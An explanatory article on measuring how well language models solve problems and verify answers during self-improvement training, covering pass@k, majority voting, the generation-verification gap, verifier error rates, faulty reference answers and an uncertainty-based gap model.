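# Measuring how well language models solve and verify problems when there are no reference answers

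## What are a solver and a verifier, and why measure them separately?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces a response by drawing tokens from these probabilities one after another. Because the draw is random, the same problem yields different responses, and some may be right while others are wrong. Since about 2022, researchers have made use of this variation by collecting a model's own responses, keeping the better ones and training the model on them. They call this self-improvement because neither a human nor a stronger model writes the training examples.

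In self-improvement, one model acts as both solver and verifier. As a solver, it receives a problem and produces a response. As a verifier, it receives a problem with one or more responses and judges them, for example by labelling a response "correct" or "incorrect", scoring it from 1 to 10, or choosing between two candidates. The verifier can also be a second model, or a simple procedure such as counting which answer comes up most often. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) define solver capability as the quality of the responses a model generates directly, and verifier capability as the quality of the responses it generates and then evaluates. Quality can mean correctness when there is an answer key. When there isn't one, researchers need a substitute, and they have tried several.

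### The self-improvement loop

Each round of the loop consists of sampling responses to many problems, judging them, and training the model on those judged good. The next round starts with the updated model.

An early version relied on an answer key. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For each of 9,741 training questions, the model wrote a short piece of reasoning and then an answer. The researchers discarded the reasoning that led to wrong answers and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the rest. They repeated the cycle with the improved model until accuracy levelled off. Problems the model never solves add nothing to this training set, so when it failed, the researchers gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning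 that led to it. The final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained a 540-billion-parameter model without an answer key. They sampled 32 responses per question from the model, took the most frequent final answer, and trained the model on every response that ended in it. One question asks for the total of a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four entrees at $20 each and a 20% tip. Two of three sampled responses reach $108, and the third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96. The vote keeps the two that reach $108, which is correct, though Huang and colleagues point out that the most consistent answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". Training raised the model's accuracy under majority voting from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

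Versions of the loop differ most in how they judge. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists filters based on the correct final answer, written safety principles, majority votes and the model's own verdicts, and treats filter quality as the bottleneck. When one model both generates and judges, its systematic biases may grow from round to round. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a model produces a wrong solution, accepts it as valid, and trains on the flawed reasoning.

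Even with an answer key, some errors can go undetected. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives an example of a response that reaches the correct final answer, 45, although one of its steps gives 9 × 5 as 50. A filter that compares only final answers keeps this response, including the wrong step, in the training data. Accuracy scores based only on final answers also count it as correct.

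### Four problems with ten samples each

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a model answers each of four problems ten times, and someone with the answer key marks the responses.

| Problem | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 sharing one wrong answer, 2 scattered |
| C | 3 | 6 sharing one wrong answer, 1 other |
| D | 0 | 4 sharing one wrong answer, 6 scattered |

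Solver accuracy is the chance that one sampled response is correct, averaged over the problems. In this example, it is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.40. Papers often call it pass@1. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Ten samples contain a correct response for A, B and C but not for D, so pass@10 is 0.75.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard estimate for values of k below the number of samples. The estimate is 1 minus the fraction of all possible sets of k responses that contain only wrong ones. With k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs. On problem A, only one pair consists of two wrong responses, so the estimate is 44/45, or 0.98. The estimates for B, C and D are 0.78, 0.53 and 0, and the average over the four problems is 0.57.

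Both measures describe what the solver can produce, but a user who wants one answer also needs a way to choose among responses. Best-of-N means sampling N responses and keeping the one that a selection rule ranks highest. The rule may use a verifier's score or the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a response. A response with probability 0.1 has a negative log-likelihood of about 2.3, and one with probability 0.01 has about 4.6, so lower values mean more likely responses. Each additional token multiplies the response's probability by another probability, so long responses tend to look unlikely even when they are good. Averaging over tokens corrects for this. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat choosing at random, while choosing by the total could do slightly worse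 than random. Sun and colleagues use both kinds of rule by discarding responses to which the model gives a low score and then choosing the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood per token.

Majority vote takes the most frequent final answer among several samples. The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which recommends 5 or 10 samples to get most of the benefit. In the example, the vote is right on A and B. On C it returns a wrong answer shared by six samples, even though three samples are correct, and on D a wrong answer wins with only four of the ten votes.

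The training step is often reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. The model samples a group of responses to each question, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a target and 0 otherwise. Training then makes responses that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16 responses per question and took the target from an answer key.

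On problem C, this reward favours the three correct responses, which score 1 against a group average of 0.3. On problem D, every response scores 0, so the group provides no training signal. Zelikman and colleagues kept only correct responses, and they show that this filter approximates reinforcement learning with the same reward, because a wrong response's contribution is multiplied by zero. The model also learns almost nothing from problems it already solves reliably, so *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which uses a different training method, filters them out.

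### What judging adds to sampling

In the example, a person who picked one response per problem at random would score 0.40 on average. A person who recognised a correct response whenever there was one would score 0.75, because D has no correct response to choose. Using a verifier to choose would therefore give a score between these two figures, or below 0.40 if the verifier prefers wrong responses. The solver's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict that score.

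Chen and colleagues' results show how wide the range can be. They tested Codex-S, a version of OpenAI's early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems, each with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether submitted code behaves as required. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. When the same model generated 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability raised the figure to 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%.

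In self-improvement, a model trains on those of its own responses that a verifier accepts. If the accepted responses are correct exactly as often as the rejected ones, the filtered training set has the same share of correct responses as the raw samples, and the model learns to do what it already did. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for improvement: the responses must vary in quality, the verifier's judgements must help identify the better ones, and the updated model must reproduce the filtered responses faithfully. The paper's generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy after filtering minus the solver's accuracy, tests the second condition on its own.

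That condition can fail even when the solver does reasonably well. Song and colleagues found that several small models, including Llama-2 7B, solved a fair number of mathematics problems but had a gap of zero or less under nearly every verification method tested. On trivia questions, large models failed too. Qwen-2 72B answered about 41% correctly, but filtering by its own judgements changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suspect that seeing a candidate answer helps very little if the model did not learn the fact in training. Where there was a gap, it shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds of the loop.

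Comparing the solver before and after training, without measuring the verifier, can also be misleading. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two models improved after one round by more than the filtering could account for. The extra improvement came from learning to put answers in the format the test required, but in a before-and-after comparison it would have looked like better reasoning.

The two abilities also seem to improve at different rates. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 500 very hard questions with known answers, then had each model judge the others' responses without seeing the correct answers. From weaker to stronger models, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. Comparing the two percentages can be misleading, though, because if a solver is right 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but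 useless for choosing a response. Accuracy after selection avoids this problem.

Solving and verifying can be related abilities even when they are measured separately. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to solve mathematics problems with models trained only to check their own solutions. Practice at checking carried over to solving, at least in mathematics. For three different starting models, those trained to check solved an average of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems over six benchmarks, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve.

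### Three ways for an answer to be missing

All the figures so far depend on having reference answers. These can be missing for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what a substitute can measure.

Often reference answers could be obtained, but nobody has collected them. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, argue that large-scale labelling becomes impractical as tasks multiply and grow harder. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also note that establishing correctness is expensive. Problems that a model writes for itself belong here too, though the question may be as faulty as the answer. *On-Policy Self-Training* points out that removing human supervision removes "quality assurance" along with the labour. In all these cases, solver accuracy has a definite value, and marking some of the answers is enough to estimate it.

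Some questions have no known answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect this to become more common as models match or overtake human experts in specialised fields. Nie and colleagues built a test from 500 such questions, chosen from roughly 3 million that had gone unanswered on the Stack Exchange websites. A response to one of them is still right or wrong, but an expert may need a long time to determine which. Nie and colleagues use language models to filter out bad answers before human review, and they concede that these validators are often wrong. To measure how often, they had to test the validators on different questions that had known answers.

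Other tasks have no single right answer. Open-ended requests such as creative writing and advice make up 56.4% of language-model use, according to a figure that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) takes from Chatterji and colleagues. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that such a request can have several valid responses, each meeting some of the request's aims better than others. Accuracy has no meaning for these tasks, and majority voting is of little use because it counts matching answers, and two good stories will not match.

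Motwani and colleagues keep the solver and verifier roles but replace correctness with a quality score between 0 and 1. They measure the solver by the expected score of one response, and the verifier by the expected score of the response the model picks from N of its own. A stronger outside model, GPT-5.2, assigns the scores, so they measure agreement with GPT-5.2's preferences. This makes their separate test with human readers important. Those readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

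For problems that have a right answer, the simplest substitute for an answer key is the most common answer among the model's responses. Zuo and colleagues give a reward of 1 to each response that matches this answer and 0 to the rest. On problem C, this method rewards the six wrong responses and penalises the three correct ones. On problem D, where a real answer key would give training no direction, it pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

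We can't tell this from the samples. On B, five responses agree, three others agree on a different answer and two stand alone. On C, six agree, three agree on a different answer and one stands alone, so C looks slightly safer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a wrong but decisive majority is in general impossible to identify without outside supervision, and that drawing more samples only makes the wrong majority more stable. Without the answer key, we can still compute the group sizes, the probabilities of the responses and the verifier's scores, but we can't directly compute the 0.40 or the 0.75. Which of these two, if either, can be recovered another way?

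## How are the two abilities defined when reference answers exist?

With an answer key, the solver's accuracy and pass@k can be computed by counting correct responses. In the four-problem example, they are 0.40 and 0.75. Verifiers are harder to measure because their judgements matter only through the responses they keep or discard. Researchers use several measures, and which of two verifiers is better can depend on the measure. The generation-verification gap of Song and colleagues is a good place to start because it applies to any solver, any verifier and any kind of score.

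### Calculating the gap

Song and colleagues begin with a utility function, which gives the true quality of each response. For a problem with a reference answer, the utility is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. J(f) is the expected utility of a solver f over problems and the responses f gives to them. With this utility, J(f) is the solver's accuracy.

The verifier has no access to the true utility. It supplies its own score as a proxy utility instead, and a weight function w converts each score into a weight. Multiplying the solver's probability of each response by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each problem again add up to 1, gives a reweighted solver, f[w]. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two:

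gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

The usual weight function is a filter, which gives a weight of 1 to responses that reach a threshold score and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which corresponds to a softer weight, exp(score/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Low-scoring responses then become less likely but remain possible. Sun and colleagues' uncertainty gap has a similar form, but uses the model's own likelihoods instead of accuracy.

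A solver that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each problem, they divide the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the solver's accuracy on that problem, and average over the problems.

The size of the gap depends on how varied the responses are and how informative the judgements are. The update error is the difference in accuracy between the trained model and the filtered responses it learns from. Training raises accuracy by at least the gap minus the update error, so if the error is larger than the gap, the model may not improve even though the verifier picked out better responses.

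Suppose a verifier in the four-problem example accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones. On problem C, it accepts on average 2.4 of the three correct responses and 2.1 of the seven wrong ones, so 53% of the responses it accepts (2.4 out of 4.5) are correct.

| Problem | Solver accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gain | Gain as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
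| A | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.544 | 0.144 | 0.34 |

The gap is 0.144 and the relative gap is 0.34. The verifier has the same acceptance rates on all four problems, yet the gain runs from 0 to 0.23. If the solver is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct responses with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

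gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gain is zero if the solver is always right or always wrong, even with a perfect verifier. This verifier would have a gap of 0 on a test of problems like D, and 0.23 on a test of problems like B and C. If it judged a different solver, whose mistakes were convincing enough that it accepted 80% of them too, its gap would be zero on every problem. So a gap describes a solver, a verifier and a set of problems together, not the verifier alone. The choice of weights also matters, since with the softer weight and β = 1, accuracy on C rises only to 0.40.

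The relative gap, which is the gain divided by 1 − p, still grows with p, so the same verifier gets 0.33 on C and 0.57 on A.

The gap also assumes that the solver can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a response. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the accuracy when the number of samples is limited. If the system submits a random accepted response and is marked wrong when there is none, its accuracy on a problem is the accuracy after filtering multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one response. With a single sample on problem C, this gives 0.24, below the 0.30 the solver achieves without a verifier. Iyengar found the same effect with software agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which models fix reported bugs in real programs. With one attempt per bug, a verifier that discarded doubtful fixes lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because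 it discarded some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

### What Song and colleagues measured

Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each problem and had the verifier judge each response once. They tested seven model families from the Qwen, Llama and Yi series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their main tests were GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, because some instruction-tuned models have already gone through a form of self-improvement, which would make the results harder to interpret.

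The verifiers received one of three kinds of prompt. In multiple choice, the model labeled a response "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gave to "Correct" was the score. In chain-of-thought verification, the model wrote a short justification and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compared responses in pairs, and the winners advanced to the next round.

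Whether a model seems able to verify can depend on the prompt. Qwen-1.5 14B solved 64% of the GSM8K problems. Keeping only the 20% of its responses with the highest multiple-choice scores lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while keeping only those that passed a chain-of-thought check raised it by 1.8. For Qwen-1.5 7B, multiple choice worked better, raising accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 4.1 for chain of thought.

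In Song and colleagues' detailed GSM8K results, Qwen-1.5 0.5B is the only small model without a positive gap, so the claim that several small models have none is too strong. Llama-2 7B had gaps between 0 and 2.3 points, and Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of eight settings.

Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute. In the Qwen-1.5 family, with scores from 1 to 10, it rose from about zero for the 0.5B model to 15% for the 72B model, with a dip at 7B. The absolute gap stayed near two points from 4B upwards. Some of the growth in the relative gap must come from better verification, since a verifier that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones has a relative gap of zero however good the solver is. But some growth would appear even if the acceptance rates stayed the same, because larger models also solve more problems. The pattern was less consistent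 outside base models, and two of the three instruction-tuned families tested did not show it.

The gap shrank quickly over repeated rounds of training, regardless of model size. On GSM8K, the rate was similar for models from 7B to 72B, and with multiple-choice verification the gap was nearly gone after one round. Over the same rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, which means the models became more reliable on problems they could often solve but lost some of their rarer correct answers. To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answer key as the verifier, and pass@k no longer fell. It fell again when Qwen-1.5 72B judged the 7B model's responses. Even a much larger verifier accepts some wrong answers, and repeated training makes the solver give those answers more often.

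The kind of task matters as well. On 288 Sudoku puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid, most models gained nothing from self-verification. This was less expected than the trivia result, because checking a completed grid takes far less work than finding one. The exception was Qwen-2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% after filtering, while Llama-3 70B lost accuracy.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that the principle that checking is easier than solving comes from the theory of computation, and does not apply to language models to the extent that they retrieve approximate matches from their training data. The Sudoku results partly fit this argument, because most of these models could not carry out even the short procedure for checking a solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested later models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found higher gains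 on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on tests of knowledge. This suggests that the principle does apply to language models once they can follow the checking procedure well enough.

### When one model judges another

Comparing a small model with a large one changes both the solver and the verifier. To separate their effects, Song and colleagues had models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families judge one another's responses. The gap grew as the verifier became more capable when the solver was fixed, and shrank as the solver became more capable when the verifier was fixed. A more capable model is therefore better at judging its own responses, but those responses are also harder to judge, and a self-verification result reflects both effects.

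Because the gap alone doesn't show which mistakes a verifier makes, researchers also report the share of correct responses it accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong responses it accepts (the false positive rate), which are 0.8 and 0.3 in the example. Plain verification accuracy can be high even for a verifier that gives every response the same verdict, as *S²R* (2025) also notes. Balanced accuracy addresses this by averaging the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected, which gives (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75 in the example.

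These rates depend on the solver as well as the verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's responses to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Most verifiers accepted most correct solutions from any solver, and accepted more of them on easy problems than on hard ones.

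Zhou and colleagues looked at the responses to explain both patterns. Weaker solvers tend to contradict themselves or make other easy-to-see mistakes, while stronger solvers tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. When judging correct solutions, verifiers often work out their own answer and compare the two, and on hard problems their own answer is more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues used another model to read the verifiers' explanations, and it classified 39.1% of those rejecting a correct response to a hard problem as containing a mistake of this kind.

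A verifier can make up for a weaker solver. On a group of fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' responses, the difference was 2.5 points.

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with verification by other models, using 37 models and nine tests. Their measure, verifier gain, is precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) minus solver accuracy. For a single problem, this equals the generation-verification gap, but over several problems the two can differ. If we pool all 40 responses in the example, the verifier accepts 20 on average, of which 12.8 are correct. Precision is then 0.64 and the gain is 0.24, compared with a gap of 0.144. The gain is higher because seven of the accepted responses come from problem A and only three from problem D, whereas the gap counts each problem equally.

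Models gained least from judging their own responses and most from judging those from a different model family. The newest models tested, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing from self-verification. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grows with computation, but they studied older base models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Counting phrases is a rough measure of checking, and the families differ in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

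Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong responses from solvers whose writing resembled their own. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at judging other model families' responses, but it reduced what they gained from judging their own. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that models trained only to solve problems hardly improved at checking solutions, and some became worse at it.

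### Ranking responses and choosing one

Many verifiers produce a score instead of a verdict. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the usual measure of how well these scores separate correct responses from wrong ones. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If we treat the example verifier's verdicts as scores of 1 and 0, its AUROC is 0.75.

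AUROC can be misleading when researchers pool responses from different problems. A verifier might recognise which problems are easy but be unable to distinguish between responses to the same problem. It would give every response to A the highest score, every response to B the next highest, and so on down to D. Because most correct responses are on the easier problems, its pooled AUROC would be 0.84, higher than the first verifier's 0.75. Yet its scores within each problem would all be equal, so it couldn't help choose a response. Iyengar found a smaller effect with real scores on SWE-Bench Verified. The AUROC was 0.79 over all responses together and 0.75 within individual tasks, because the verifier gave higher scores to fixes for easier bugs.

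A more direct measure is best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the response that the verifier ranks highest is correct. A verifier that ranks well overall can still do badly on this measure if it gives a few wrong responses extremely high scores. Iyengar tested a score that combines the outputs of many verifiers. Choosing the top-scored response gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, compared with about 81% when language models acting as judges gave accept or reject verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the same score gave about 43% accuracy, less than the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

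Best-of-N accuracy is easier to interpret as a position between pass@1 and pass@k. In the example, a random choice among the accepted responses is right about 54% of the time. This is 14.4 percentage points above pass@1, or 41% of the 35-point gap between pass@1 and pass@10.

Papers sometimes call the part that remains the "generation-verification gap". Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define it as pass@k minus the accuracy of the selected response, which is 0.75 − 0.544 = 0.206 in the example. A better verifier has a smaller gap under this definition but a larger one under the definition of Song and colleagues.

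Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* measured selection on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. With eight samples per problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems. When it chose among its own responses, it was right on 41.9%. Jain calculates that this recovers 36% of the available improvement over a single response, which implies that a single response is right about 35% of the time. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its own available improvement.

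Jain treats the shortfall as a ceiling on how far a model can improve by judging itself. Self-selection still scored about seven points higher than picking a response at random, so the model had something to learn from its own judgements. The shortfall was larger for the stronger of the two solvers, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Compared with self-selection, a stronger verifier from another family scored 3.5 points higher and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. These results are also tentative, because on 86 problems the differences amount to three more correct choices and two fewer. Majority voting did not close the shortfall either.

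### Recognising facts and producing them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that researchers use the same term for different kinds of gap. The gap can be computational, as in mathematics, where checking an answer may take less work than finding it. It can be aesthetic, as when a model prefers good writing that it could not have produced. Or it can be factual, as when a model can't name a capital city but recognises the name when shown it.

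For factual questions, Davidson and colleagues measure generation as the probability that a model produces the right answer. To measure verification, they give the model a mix of right and wrong answers to judge, then subtract from its score what it could get by always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a model that accepts every answer scores 0.9, so a verifier has to beat 0.9 to count as useful.

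In their main experiment, they trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. The researchers also changed some answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to judge them.

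Larger commercial models show a similar difference between recall and recognition. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When asked to check a given score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time.

This appears to conflict with the finding of Song and colleagues that models have almost no gap on trivia. By the formula, filtering with GPT 5.4's rates should raise a solver's accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the calculation assumes that the solver gives both right and wrong scores for the same game. If it always gets half the games right and always gets the other half wrong, filtering can't help, because the solver never produces a right score for the games it gets wrong.

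The calculation also assumes that a model rejects its own mistakes as easily as wrong answers supplied by researchers. That seems doubtful, since its own mistakes are answers it found plausible. In a test on music charts, Davidson and colleagues found that models were less likely to reject a song if it had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than if it was chosen at random from the top ten. This experiment measured recognition of supplied answers, whereas Song and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering a model's own answers, so the two sets of results are compatible.

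### Errors in the reference answers

All these measures rely on the answer key being correct, but sometimes it is wrong. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) gives an example from SciBench, a set of university science problems. Event A has a probability of 0.8, event B has a probability of 0.5, and the probability that at least one of them happens is 0.9. The problem is to find the probability that both happen. This is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4, but the key gives 0.9, so a correct response counts as wrong.

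Such errors can change scores considerably. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and retested eight models. Their accuracy rose by 7–10 points overall and by 30–40 points on the questions with faulty wording or answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to the answers of 114 models, looking for suspicious questions in seven benchmarks. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others from older datasets whose labels nobody had rechecked.

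Another way to find faulty keys is to look at questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for several statistics exams and found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in one exam had wrong keys. The method misses a wrong key if the models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

A faulty key also distorts the measured gap and can make a good verifier appear to lower accuracy. Suppose the key for problem C is wrong, and the answer shared by six of the ten responses is correct. The verifier still accepts 80% of the truly correct responses and 30% of the others. Filtering then raises true accuracy on C from 0.60 to 0.80, but accuracy measured against the key falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Over the four problems, the measured gap falls to about 0.05, while the true gap is about 0.14.

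Even when the reference answer is correct, the program that compares answers can make mistakes. In an audit of physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) distinguishes grader errors, in which a correct response is marked wrong, from faulty questions and reference answers. Grader errors occur mainly with rule-based programs, which may not recognise a correct formula written in an equivalent form or with a different convention. When a verifier correctly accepts such a response, the measurement records a false acceptance.

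Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning can distort the gap too. In one of their prompts, Song and colleagues tell the verifier to give a score of 10 only if both the answer and the derivation are right. A verifier that follows this instruction may discard a response that is correct under the 0/1 utility, which lowers the measured gap even though the judgement was sensible.

In programming, the reference is usually a set of unit tests, and an incorrect program can pass them. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, the programming problems Chen and colleagues used to test Codex, with a much larger set of tests for the same problems. Among programs that failed the larger set, the share that had passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this share rose almost in step with the model's accuracy, so the original tests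 were less reliable at catching incorrect programs from better models.

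## Can the model's own uncertainty define both abilities?

All the measures in the previous section need an answer key, though the key may contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues define both abilities without one, using the probabilities the model assigns to its own responses. They call the negative log-likelihood of a response its uncertainty, and treat low uncertainty as high capability. They argue that many datasets have no reference answers and that correctness is hard to define for open-ended tasks, whereas a model's probabilities are available for any response.

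### Two uncertainties and the gap between them

To measure the solver, Sun and colleagues sample one response to each problem and average the negative log-likelihoods:

U_s = −(1/n) × Σ log π(response | problem)

Here n is the number of problems and π(response | problem) is the probability the model assigns to the response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, so a response with probability e^(−40) has an uncertainty of 40 nats.

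Because the model draws its responses from these probabilities, the expected value of U_s is the entropy of the responses, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across them. Entropy doesn't depend on which responses are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong solution every time has an uncertainty of zero, the best possible value, while one that writes a correct solution in many different ways has a high uncertainty.

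To measure the verifier, the model samples N responses to each problem, gives each a score from 0 to 1, and discards those below a threshold. Among the remaining responses, the selection rule takes the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood per token. The verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the average negative log-likelihood of these selected responses. Sun and colleagues combine scores with likelihoods because selecting by score alone might give unstable results. The uncertainty gap, their counterpart to Song and colleagues' gap in accuracy, is

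G = U_s − U_v

### A gap without any judgement

The uncertainty gap can be large even when the verifier contributes nothing. Suppose a model samples four equally long responses to one problem.

| Response | Negative log-likelihood (nats) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | No |
| 3 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 60 | Yes |

The verifier accepts all four responses, so the rule selects the most likely one, response 2. The four average 45 nats and response 2 has 30, a gap of 15 nats. By this measure, the model verifies better than it solves, but selecting response 2 lowers its accuracy from 75% to 0.

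The gap can be positive even without the unfavourable numbers in this example. When the responses are equally long and the verifier accepts them all, the gap is never negative, because the lowest of several values can't be higher than their average. Suppose the negative log-likelihoods are independent of correctness and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 nats. Selecting the most likely of 2 responses then gives an expected gap of about 6 nats, which rises to about 18 nats with 16 responses and 23 with 64. In each case, the selected response is as likely to be correct as a random one.

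The gap can also be negative when responses differ in length, because the rule compares uncertainty per token but U_v adds it up over the whole response. For example, if one response has 100 tokens and a total of 40 nats, and another has 200 tokens and a total of 60, the rule selects the longer one because it has 0.3 nats per token, compared with 0.4 for the shorter. The average of the two totals is 50 nats, so the gap is 50 − 60 = −10 nats, even though the rule worked as intended. For the same reason, a model that learns to write shorter solutions lowers its total uncertainty even if its uncertainty per token doesn't fall.

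The effect of the verifier's judgements depends on the threshold, which Sun and colleagues omit from their published list of training settings. If the verifier outputs only "true" or "false", any threshold above zero keeps only the responses labelled true. If it outputs scores between 0 and 1, a low threshold makes selection depend almost entirely on likelihood.

### Equations for a training run

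Sun and colleagues use the two uncertainties to describe how a model changes during self-improvement. They borrow the idea of potential energy from physics. The gap acts as a store of energy that drives improvement and runs down as training continues. With time t measured in epochs (passes through the training problems), their equations are

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE

E is the potential energy, an increasing function f(G) of the gap that equals zero when the gap is zero. The constants α and β set how fast the two uncertainties fall. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, which means the solver improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

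dG/dt = −(α − β)E

so the gap shrinks for as long as E is positive.

For most choices of f, this equation has no simple solution. Sun and colleagues therefore replace f with its tangent at the starting gap G₀, a straight line that they write as E ≈ kG − b. The rate of change of the gap is then −(α − β)(kG − b), which is zero when G = b/k. The distance between the gap and b/k shrinks at a rate proportional to that distance, which means that it decays exponentially:

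G(t) = b/k + δe^(−rt), where δ = G₀ − b/k and r = k(α − β)

Putting this back into the first two equations and integrating gives

U_s(t) = U_s(0) − [α/(α − β)] × δ(1 − e^(−rt))

U_v(t) = U_v(0) − [β/(α − β)] × δ(1 − e^(−rt))

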